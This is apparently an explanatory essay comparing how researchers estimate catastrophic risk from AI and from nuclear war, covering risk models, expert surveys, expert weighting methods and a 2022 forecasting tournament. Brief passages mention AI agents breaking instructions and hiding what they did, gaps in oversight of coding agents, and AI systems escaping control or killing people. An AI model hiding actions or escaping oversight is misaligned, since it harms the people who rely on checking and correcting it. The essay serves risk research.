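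The researchers drew thousands of random values from the ranges each expert gave to get a range of possible losses instead of a single figure. The AI systems of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered them in the other two. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to the AI estimator giving overly narrow ranges. In the ransomware scenario, where humans and the AI estimator could be compared, the humans expected much larger increases in total risk, some more than ten times as large.

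The models leave out most of what a comparison with nuclear war would need. They omit defenders' responses and entirely new kinds of attack, and they assume that criminals have full access to the AI system despite its safeguards. The method also handles rare, extreme losses poorly because it relies on experts' estimates of averages. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Some inputs also became outdated quickly. The study treated an AI that could solve all of Cybench as a future case, but by mid-2026 the best systems solved about 93% of it.

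Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used the method to estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to worldwide cybercrime losses. They started from a baseline of $500 billion, which is uncertain by a factor of ten, and chose most of the other inputs themselves. They assumed that AI would not benefit defenders. If defensive AI stopped three-quarters of the harm from low-skill attacks, the added losses would fall to about $31 billion a year.

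They found too little evidence for any such figure on biological weapons, the kind of AI misuse whose death toll might come closest to a nuclear war's. Their biological model has six stages, and AI affects some more than others because it can supply information, but some stages depend on materials and laboratory skill. If one physical stage has a 1% chance of success, the overall chance cannot exceed 1%, even with perfect information at every other stage.

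That reasoning depends on choosing the right gates. Where attackers have several ways past a stage, the stage needs an OR gate. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance of passing the stage is 27%. A model that includes only one route would understate the whole attack's probability by a factor of almost three.

### Loss of control and the scenarios nobody has written

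Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues conclude in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) that every stage of this method fails when applied to the loss of human control over AI. There is no accepted list of steps, the historical rate of catastrophes is zero, and tests of what AI systems tend to do are too immature to serve as inputs. They also set aside fault trees and event trees, because those methods depend on identifying a part that fails or an event that triggers the disaster, and control could erode gradually while every part works as designed.

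They instead looked for gaps in how an AI company supervises coding agents on its own systems. In the published safety frameworks, for instance, they found that someone has the authority to expand an AI system's deployment, but no one is named who can cut it back. A company could act on a finding like this but can't derive a probability from it.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scored 13 AI models on behavior that might precede a loss of control, then ran them through simulated scenarios. The scores correlated strongly with how often the models failed (r = 0.84). This is useful for comparing AI models, but failure rates in simulations don't give the chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on how often such situations arise and whether people can recover from them.

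*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is that nobody can assign a probability to an event nobody has thought of. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those known only to God. It proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate each scenario's probability and losses. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them and commission the next scenario, so that catastrophes steadily move out of the third group.

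The underlying mathematics comes from insurance. In its simplest form, total losses up to time $t$ are

$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)}Z_i,$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes so far and $Z_i$ is the loss from each. If catastrophes of one type arrive at a steady rate of $\lambda$ a year, the expected loss is $\lambda t$ times the average loss. One catastrophe per century, at an average of $500 billion, would cost $5 billion a year.

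The US government's terrorism insurance program provides a precedent. The government gave insurers a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner and wind speed, and asked them to estimate their losses. The insurers could do so because they knew which buildings and workers they covered. However, the government told them to assume that the bomb had gone off. *Dark Speculation* also calls for a probability, and underwriters have no claims history for AI catastrophes to draw on. The proposal could make the list of scenarios much more complete, but I expect the probabilities to remain about as uncertain as before.

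### How many people would die

A ranking also needs an estimate of the harm an event would cause, and these estimates are far more developed for nuclear war than for AI. Physicists can calculate the blast, heat and radiation from a given bomb over a given city. Climate and crop models can then estimate the famine that would follow as soot from burning cities rose into the upper atmosphere, blocked sunlight and caused harvests to fail.

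Lili Xia and colleagues modelled this chain for wars of several sizes in *Global Food Insecurity and Famine* (2022), assuming that international food trade stops.

| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 100 weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, 500 weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States–Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

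Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory dispute the soot estimate. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), they simulated the fires from 100 small weapons used between India and Pakistan. In the simulation, only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. That is one twenty-fifth of the figure in the table's first row, and too little for a nuclear winter. Alan Robock and other nuclear winter researchers replied that the simulation modeled the city on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a dense South Asian city. The Los Alamos group answered that adding fuel made little difference.

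The dispute matters a great deal for a ranking that uses a threshold of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million deaths. Direct deaths stay below that threshold in every row, even for a war between the United States and Russia. Famine pushes the total past it in the two larger wars. Reisner and colleagues simulated only the smallest war, so their result does not show what thousands of larger weapons would do. But someone who expects little soot from any war should put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe this large much lower than someone who trusts Xia and colleagues, even if they agree on the chance of war.

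No comparable model exists for loss of control over AI. Researchers can argue about how much soot a burning city produces because fires obey known physics and parts of the answer can be tested. Nobody has equations for calculating how many people would die if an AI system escaped control. Carlsmith's estimate for that entire step rests on two judgments, the 40% and 95% he assigns to his last two premises.

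### Whether long chains come out too low

Multiplying many probabilities can give a small number even when each step looks likely. Ten steps at 80% each come to 11%, while ten at 95% come to 60%. People often hesitate to write 95%, so a long chain can make the final estimate too low. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Small errors also compound. Raising the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 13%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.6%.

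Estimating a step without assuming that the earlier steps have happened has the same effect. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, safeguards have turned out to work badly, and the next step should look more likely than it does today. Jackson and colleagues find a similar problem in current AI risk models, most of which assume that their inputs are independent. But an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. A model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that could be related in this way, too many for most experts to estimate.

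Missing branches also lower the total. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start. When the psychologists removed some branches, people should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" to about 47%, but they raised it only to 14%. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought many AI risk estimates may be lower bounds for this reason.

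Chains can also produce high estimates of danger. Someone could list five things that must go right for advanced AI to be safe, give each a 70% chance, and conclude that disaster has an 83% chance. One fair check is to build one chain for safety and another for disaster, then see whether their probabilities add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one chain is wrong. The same check applies to nuclear war, and a ranking that compares a six-step estimate for AI with a one-step estimate for nuclear war may partly reflect the number of steps.

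### When the model itself is wrong

Every figure so far assumes that the model is sound. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg show how much this assumption matters for very small risks. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a serious flaw, and the risk is 1 in 100 if it does. The total is

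$$0.000001\times0.999+0.01\times0.001\approx0.000011,$$

or about 11 in a million. Ten of those eleven come from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly help.

Careful work sometimes contains serious flaws. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 megatons because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the lithium isotopes in the fuel.

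The correction can change a comparison even if it applies equally to both sides. Suppose one model gives a nuclear risk of 1 in 1,000 and another gives an AI risk of 1 in 1,000,000, so the nuclear risk is 1,000 times as large. With the same allowance for flaws as above, the nuclear figure barely changes, but the AI figure becomes 11 times as large, and the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 92.

For larger estimates, a flaw in the model can make the answer too high or too low. Suppose there is an even chance that Carlsmith's six premises are the wrong way to divide up the problem. His 5% estimate becomes 3% if the risk in that case is 1%, and 12.5% if it is 20%. The risk in that case can't be calculated from the model, so it has to come from someone's overall judgment.

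## Expert surveys and structured elicitation

Researchers have collected overall judgments of risk with widely varying care. One person can write down a table of probabilities, or a survey team can ask thousands of people the same question. Structured elicitation, a more careful approach, uses a fixed procedure to get probabilities from experts and combine them. Some versions first test how good each expert's estimates are.

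### One author's table

The most quoted ranking of AI against nuclear war comes from one person, the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the chance that various threats will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He gave AI a 1 in 10 chance, 100 times the 1 in 1,000 he gave nuclear war. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and asteroids and comets at 1 in a million.

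In Ord's sense, an existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. A nuclear war that killed three billion people would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt. The ranking therefore applies to the most extreme outcomes, and someone could accept it and still think nuclear war is more likely than AI to kill 800 million people. Ord also factors in the efforts people will probably make against each threat.

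Ord wrote that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure is three times too high and the nuclear one three times too low, the AI risk is still about 11 times the nuclear risk, so the ranking holds within Ord's stated uncertainty. In an interview, Ord broke the 10% into a 50% chance that people build AI more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity fails to come through the transition. But someone who puts the second probability at 0.1% would get 0.05% for AI and rank nuclear war higher.

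AI researchers also give personal estimates in public, and the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collect several from this year. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These three estimates can't be meaningfully averaged because their time frames and policy assumptions differ.

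### Simple surveys

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave an informal questionnaire to attendees at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. They asked how likely each threat was to cause a million deaths, a billion deaths or human extinction by 2100. These were some of the median answers.

| Threat | At least 1 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
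| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |

Respondents to Sandberg and Bostrom's survey thought nuclear war was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. The survey usefully had the same people rate every threat at several levels of harm. However, these people had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. The figures are also old, and they rank nanotechnology weapons level with AI, which few people would do today.

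Later surveys reached far more people but asked them only about AI. The best known come from AI Impacts, an American research project that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey invited people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was about three times as high because a minority gave very large figures. The median was also 5% among respondents who were asked only about the next hundred years.

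Other surveys ask about attitudes instead of probabilities. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers for their views, including what worried them most. Karanam concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most were not very concerned about this threat. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about false information, which is already spreading.

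The newest survey of AI researchers found that more than half favor slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This is evidence of serious concern, but it can't be converted into a probability, since one researcher might want a pause because of a 50% risk and another because even a 2% risk is unacceptable. It also doesn't show how researchers rank AI against nuclear war, because they could favor a pause without having a view on nuclear risk.

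*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the AI Impacts extinction question. The models learned from much of the same human writing, including reports of these surveys, so their answers are not independent and their agreement adds little evidence about the risk.

### Cooke's method

A simple survey gives every respondent equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at TU Delft, developed a method that weights experts by how well they do on a test. He set it out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), and engineers and scientists have used it to study subjects such as reactor accidents, volcanoes and melting ice sheets.

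The analyst first writes test questions, often about ten, on quantities from the experts' field. The analyst knows the true values or will learn them soon, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers that the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values will fall in the four bins, from lowest to highest.

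The calibration score measures how well the results fit that pattern. Let $p_i$ be the expected share of true values in bin $i$ and $s_i$ the actual share. The mismatch is

$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i},$$

which is zero for a perfect match. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by bad luck.

Suppose an expert gives ranges for ten quantities, and the counts of true values in the four bins are 1, 4, 5 and 0. The expert's score is about 0.68. A second expert gives ranges that are too narrow, and the counts are 4, 1, 2 and 3. Seven of the ten true values lie outside ranges that should have held nine, and the score is about 0.0001.

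Calibration alone would reward experts who give very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. It rises as an expert's ranges become narrower compared with an even spread over all plausible values. An expert's weight is

$$w=\text{calibration}\times\text{information},$$

and the analyst can set it to zero for anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. The panel's answer to the real question is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Even if the second expert is twice as informative, the first gets more than 3,000 times the weight.

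The weights seem to help. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested them on 33 past studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. The weighted panels usually did better than equally weighted ones.

### What could test a forecast of AI catastrophe

Test questions are useful only if experts who answer them well also tend to answer the real question well. An ice-sheet expert can be tested on recent ice loss, which depends on the same physics as future loss. For AI, an analyst could ask for a model's score on a benchmark six months from now, the price of computing power or the number of new entries in the AI Incident Database. The answers would show who follows the field closely, but an expert could get them all right and still have no idea whether an AI system that escaped human control would kill anyone.

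Questions drawn from unpublished records would be better. AI companies have investigated many cases of agents breaking their instructions, and experts could estimate how often the agents hid what they had done or how long people took to notice. For nuclear war, the questions could come from newly declassified files on old crises. But these questions would test judgment about small failures, and the link between small failures and catastrophe is disputed.

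Rare events would be hard to assess even with a perfect set of questions. Cooke's three numbers give almost no information about outcomes with a probability below 5%. An expert who sees a 3% chance of a billion deaths from AI by 2050 could give a 95% value in the thousands, just like an expert who sees no such chance. An analyst could instead ask for probabilities of yes-or-no events, but would need a great many of them. As with the nuclear near misses, dozens of events that don't happen provide little evidence of whether an expert who gave each a 1% chance was more accurate than one who gave each 0.1%.

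### Delphi and IDEA

Other procedures can work without test questions because they try to improve estimates by letting experts compare reasons. The Delphi method dates from the early 1950s, when the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. The experts answered separately, received information that others had asked for, and answered again over several rounds. Their estimates first ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and ended between 167 and 360.

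Anonymity makes it easier for people to change their minds and harder for a senior person to dominate. But no one could check the RAND figures, and agreement doesn't show that a panel's estimates are accurate, because its members may have talked each other into the same mistake.

Researchers in Australia developed the IDEA protocol, which combines private estimates with open discussion. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest one and a best guess. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymous results, and the group discusses why they differ. Experts often discover that they understood the question differently. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates, so the experts don't have to agree. If test questions are available, the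 facilitator can weight the experts as Cooke does.

### The 272-expert study of AI risks

The largest recent exercise of this kind for AI used the Delphi method. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them, and could revise their own answers.

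The experts assessed 24 AI risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI misalignment. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over five years, according to how likely they thought each level was: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organizations and governments add no new AI safeguards and once assuming that they add practical, cost-effective ones.

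The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if no new safeguards are introduced.

| AI risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval for the panel's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
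| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

With practical safeguards, the first three figures in the table of largest falls dropped 9 or 10 points, to 12% for dangerous capabilities, 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 7% for competition. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or higher.

"Catastrophic" has a much lower threshold here than in most of the literature on extinction. It means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm on a civilizational scale to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage in 2005, would meet the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. An expert could therefore give cyberattacks a 20% chance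 of causing a catastrophe while expecting hardly any deaths.

The study ranks AI risks only against one another. Its 21.5% figure and Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war refer to different levels of harm over different time periods. The panel would probably have rated war close to 100% on the same scale, since the war in Ukraine alone has caused more than $100 billion of damage.

Even the order among AI risks is uncertain. The intervals in the table overlap, and they describe only how much the panel's average might vary with a different sample of similar experts. The categories overlap too. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Because of this overlap, the figures cannot be added up. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance,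 that combined chance would be 85%. If they were mostly different names for the same few events, it could be close to 21.5%.

International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) also misreported the 21.5% as a share of scientists. Its headline continued, "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities." The figure is the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm, which could be the same whether everyone said 21.5% or about a fifth were certain and the rest saw no risk.

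### Surveys that put AI and war on one list

Two regular surveys compare several kinds of threat. The World Economic Forum runs the first, which appears in its *Global Risks Report 2026*. The Forum asks more than a thousand people from business, government, universities and civil society about more than 30 global risks. Each respondent picks the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in the current year, and rates how severe each risk would be over the next two and ten years.

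Geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tools such as tariffs and sanctions against rivals) ranked first for 2026 and over two years. Armed conflict involving states ranked second for 2026 and fifth over two years. Harm from AI ranked 30th over two years, but over ten years it rose to fifth while armed conflict fell out of the top ten.

These ranks contain no probabilities or death tolls. In the one-year question, a risk that every respondent considered second most likely would get no votes. Nuclear war has no entry of its own, so a respondent who fears it might choose armed conflict or a separate entry that groups nuclear with biological and chemical hazards. The lists do show what influential people worry about, which can change quickly. Geoeconomic confrontation, for example, rose eight places on the two-year list in a single year.

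The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, runs a survey that is closer to a risk assessment. For its annual Preventive Priorities Survey, it asks American foreign policy experts to rate about 30 possible conflicts on how likely each is to happen or get worse in the coming year and how much it would affect American interests. The Council then sorts the conflicts into three tiers. The 2026 edition put a crisis over Taiwan in the top tier, along with a highly disruptive cyberattack on American infrastructure, the entry closest to an AI threat.

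A renewed war between India and Pakistan ranked only in the second tier because respondents expected it to have a moderate effect on American interests. If that war became nuclear, it could cause the kind of famine that Xia and colleagues modeled. Its low rank reflects the survey's focus on American interests and its one-year horizon, so it is a poor guide to the danger to the world. The list also names events, not technologies, so it can't rank AI as a whole against nuclear weapons.

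In a separate CFR survey of 350 foreign policy experts about AI up to 2035, more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions such as courts and regulators would keep pace with AI. These answers are a reason to expect weak safeguards, but the survey did not compare AI with other threats.

### Who answers

Most attempts to compare threats take the AI figure from AI specialists and the nuclear figure from nuclear specialists, so a gap between the figures might reflect differences between the groups rather than the hazards. Suppose AI specialists give AI a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe and nuclear war 2%, while nuclear specialists give AI 1% and nuclear war 4%. Taking each group's figure for its own field puts AI ahead, 6% to 4%, even though nuclear specialists rank the two threats in the opposite order. Only asking both groups about both hazards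 would reveal this disagreement. The organizers of the 2022 forecasting tournament asked participants about several threats partly for this reason.

Specialists may overrate their own field's danger because people who fear a technology are more likely to study its risks. They may also underrate it, as AI researchers might to protect their careers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may lean toward concern. Some members volunteered through a public form, and only 20% of the 826 experts whom the team invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey.

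AI Impacts had the same difficulty with its much larger sample. Its 2023 invitation reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of the recipients responded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have had an alarmist bias, but the response rate alone can't show whether it did. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Based on the lower figure, the share among everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 91%. The organizers tried to limit this problem by revealing little about the subject in the invitation, so the true figure is probably far from either extreme.

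### How wording changes the answer

The 2023 AI Impacts survey inadvertently showed that expert estimates of AI risk can be inconsistent. One group of researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI, and their median answer was 10%. The second event is a case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause seems to have raised the estimates by making the disaster easier to imagine.

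Respondents were also inconsistent about timing. They gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but for every occupation they put the 50% date at 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, although the two events are nearly the same. A risk estimate based on one date would be very different from an estimate based on the other.

The largest recorded effect of answer format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, the American non-profit that ran the 2022 tournament. It asked members of the public how likely human extinction was by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%, or 1 in 20. Those who filled in "1 in ___" gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is about 750,000 times smaller.

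Part of the gap may come from the examples of very unlikely events that accompanied the odds question. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader asked whether high expert estimates of AI risk might also result from the percentage format. An institute employee replied that experts had mostly formed views beforehand and that superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, were used to handling probabilities. Both groups should therefore be less sensitive to format. This is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of 750, more than the 100-fold gap between AI and nuclear war in Ord's table.

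If the percentage format inflates every threat by about the same factor, people who use it for both AI and nuclear war will still rank them correctly, even though their estimates are too high. The format is more likely to distort rankings that combine separate studies. Surveys of AI researchers usually ask for percentages, while engineers often state the risk of rare accidents as one in so many thousand, so a difference between the two may come partly from the format.

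## Forecasting tournaments that asked about several threats

A forecasting tournament can avoid some of the problems of combining separate studies by asking the same people about every threat, with the same definitions and answer format. The largest attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts in various fields. (Some of the institute's articles swap these two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the nuclear questions, so there must have been more than 80.)

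For every hazard, the tournament defined a catastrophe as the hazard killing more than 10% of living people within five years, and extinction as the hazard reducing the human population below 5,000. Participants estimated the probability of each by the end of 2030, 2050 and 2100. The nuclear questions covered use by states and terrorists, and launches prompted by a false alarm. They excluded reactor accidents, dirty bombs and bombs that go off by accident, which the institute's experts did not think could plausibly kill so many people.

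### Four stages and two kinds of reward

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described the procedure in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams and could revise their answers. In the third stage, the organizers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote explanations at every stage, totaling more than five million words. Teammates voted for the most useful comments, and the winners received cash prizes.

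Rewarding accuracy was harder, because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe this slow feedback in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a basic obstacle to running tournaments about existential risk. For dates after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately scored higher. The method assumes that someone who understands how others reason probably reasons well too. But because it rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, it gives no reward to someone who is right when everybody else is wrong.

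Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of every risk. Among AI experts, for example, the top fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. No one knows whether reciprocal scores predict accuracy over many decades. If they do, that would be a good reason to favor the lower figures. Superforecasters also had an advantage in the scoring. They beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who form a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts with one another for years.

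### Which threat came first

These are the median forecasts for 2100 at the end of the tournament.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Their ranking of the two therefore reverses at some death toll between 800 million and nearly everyone. The 2008 Oxford survey found a similar reversal, although its respondents had far less time to think.

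Domain experts put AI first for both events, but AI experts gave the AI figures in their column and 13 nuclear experts gave the nuclear figures. Only the superforecasters' column shows how a single group ranked the threats. The institute also surveyed 478 college graduates, whose median estimate was 2% for extinction from either cause.

Dividing each extinction figure by the catastrophe figure shows where the reversal comes from. For superforecasters, about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones. For the domain experts, the shares are 25% and 7%. (These are rough, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the typical person's ratio.)

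The participants' written arguments help explain the low nuclear share. One was that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. Many thought that a war would need either a very large number of weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter to kill even 10% of humanity. Some doubted that even a global war would cause a nuclear winter, while others expected one after a small exchange between India and Pakistan. The institute found that this was a major source of disagreement about nuclear risk.

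Some participants said the same about AI. About two million people live in the Sahara, and an AI system that had defeated its human rivals would gain little by hunting them down. But remoteness offers less protection against an AI system whose goals did require killing everyone, because it could keep killing, whereas a nuclear war ends when the weapons run out.

The reversal also makes it hard to rank the two threats by expected deaths. Suppose the world has eight billion people and a catastrophe short of extinction kills one billion on average. The superforecasters' medians then imply about 48 million expected deaths from AI and 45 million from nuclear weapons. If such a catastrophe kills two billion, nuclear weapons rank first, with 84 million expected deaths to AI's 65 million. Someone who trusts Xia and colleagues' famine estimates for the larger wars would also rank nuclear weapons first.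 The domain experts' medians put AI well ahead under both assumptions. These totals exclude events that kill less than 10% of humanity.

### The fivefold ratio

Domain experts' extinction estimates were 7.9 times as high as superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times as high for nuclear weapons. Because these factors are similar, the groups nearly agreed on the ratio between the two risks. Superforecasters rated extinction from AI 5.1 times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, and domain experts rated it 5.5 times as likely. This similarity doesn't necessarily mean that the groups independently found how much more dangerous AI is.

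The forecasts for earlier dates are a reason to doubt this.

| Extinction by | Superforecasters: AI | Superforecasters: nuclear | Ratio | Domain experts: AI | Domain experts: nuclear | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 1 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 3 | 1.1% | 0.12% | 9 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5 | 3% | 0.55% | 5 |

The two groups' ratios differ tenfold for 2030 and threefold for 2050, so the match for 2100 could easily be a coincidence. If the groups had the same view of how the hazards compare, their ratios should be close at every date. The table also shows that the ranking depends on the date, since superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but thought AI was the more likely cause by 2050.

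The groups were not independent either. They spent months reading each other's arguments and forecasts, and reciprocal scoring rewarded them for reading closely. The AI questions came with a list of earlier estimates, including Ord's 10% and several of 5%, which could have pulled both groups' AI figures toward those numbers. The list can't directly explain the ratio, though, because Ord's own ratio was 100 to 1.

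The private forecasts from the first stage would be a better test of independence. At that stage, the median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. If the nuclear medians were the same as at the end, the ratios of AI risk to nuclear risk would have been about 7 and 11, much further apart than at the end.

The experts' ratio also depends heavily on 13 people. The tournament's 15 specialists in general existential risk gave a median of 0.7% for nuclear extinction, and experts in other fields gave 0.19%. Dividing the AI experts' 3% by these figures gives ratios of about 4 and 16. AI ranks first for extinction by 2100 in every case, so the evidence supports the order better than any particular ratio.

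Even the superforecasters' ranking reflects what they expected from AI in 2022. They made their last updates on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out, and in a survey after the tournament they gave only a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labor) would exist by 2070. When the survey asked them to assume that it would, their median forecast for human extinction by 2100 was 1%, while the same people had given 0.225% for AI extinction in the tournament. Someone who expects faster AI progress but otherwise shares their views should therefore put AI further ahead of nuclear weapons than they did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress on the questions that have since resolved.

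### How far apart the individuals were

Group medians can obscure wide disagreement. Among superforecasters who gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability above zero, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts' estimates fell between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Superforecasters agreed more about nuclear extinction. Many put its probability at around 1 in 1,000, though one put it at 1 in a trillion.

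Comparing medians can even give the wrong idea of how a group ranks two threats. Suppose three forecasters answer as follows.

| | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Forecaster 2 | 1% | 10% |
| Forecaster 3 | 10% | 0.1% |

Two of the three people think nuclear weapons are ten times as dangerous as the other threat, but both medians are 1%, which makes the threats look equal. To find out how people rank threats, an analyst has to compare each person's own answers before summarizing the group.

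The Forecasting Research Institute found that people in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile civilization is, or how well governments respond to danger, and have little to do with any one technology. Such views would raise or lower a person's estimates for both threats being compared, which is a modest reason to trust people's rankings more than their absolute numbers.

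However, experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Scientists can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth from millions of years of evidence, and the two groups diverged on threats that have no such record.

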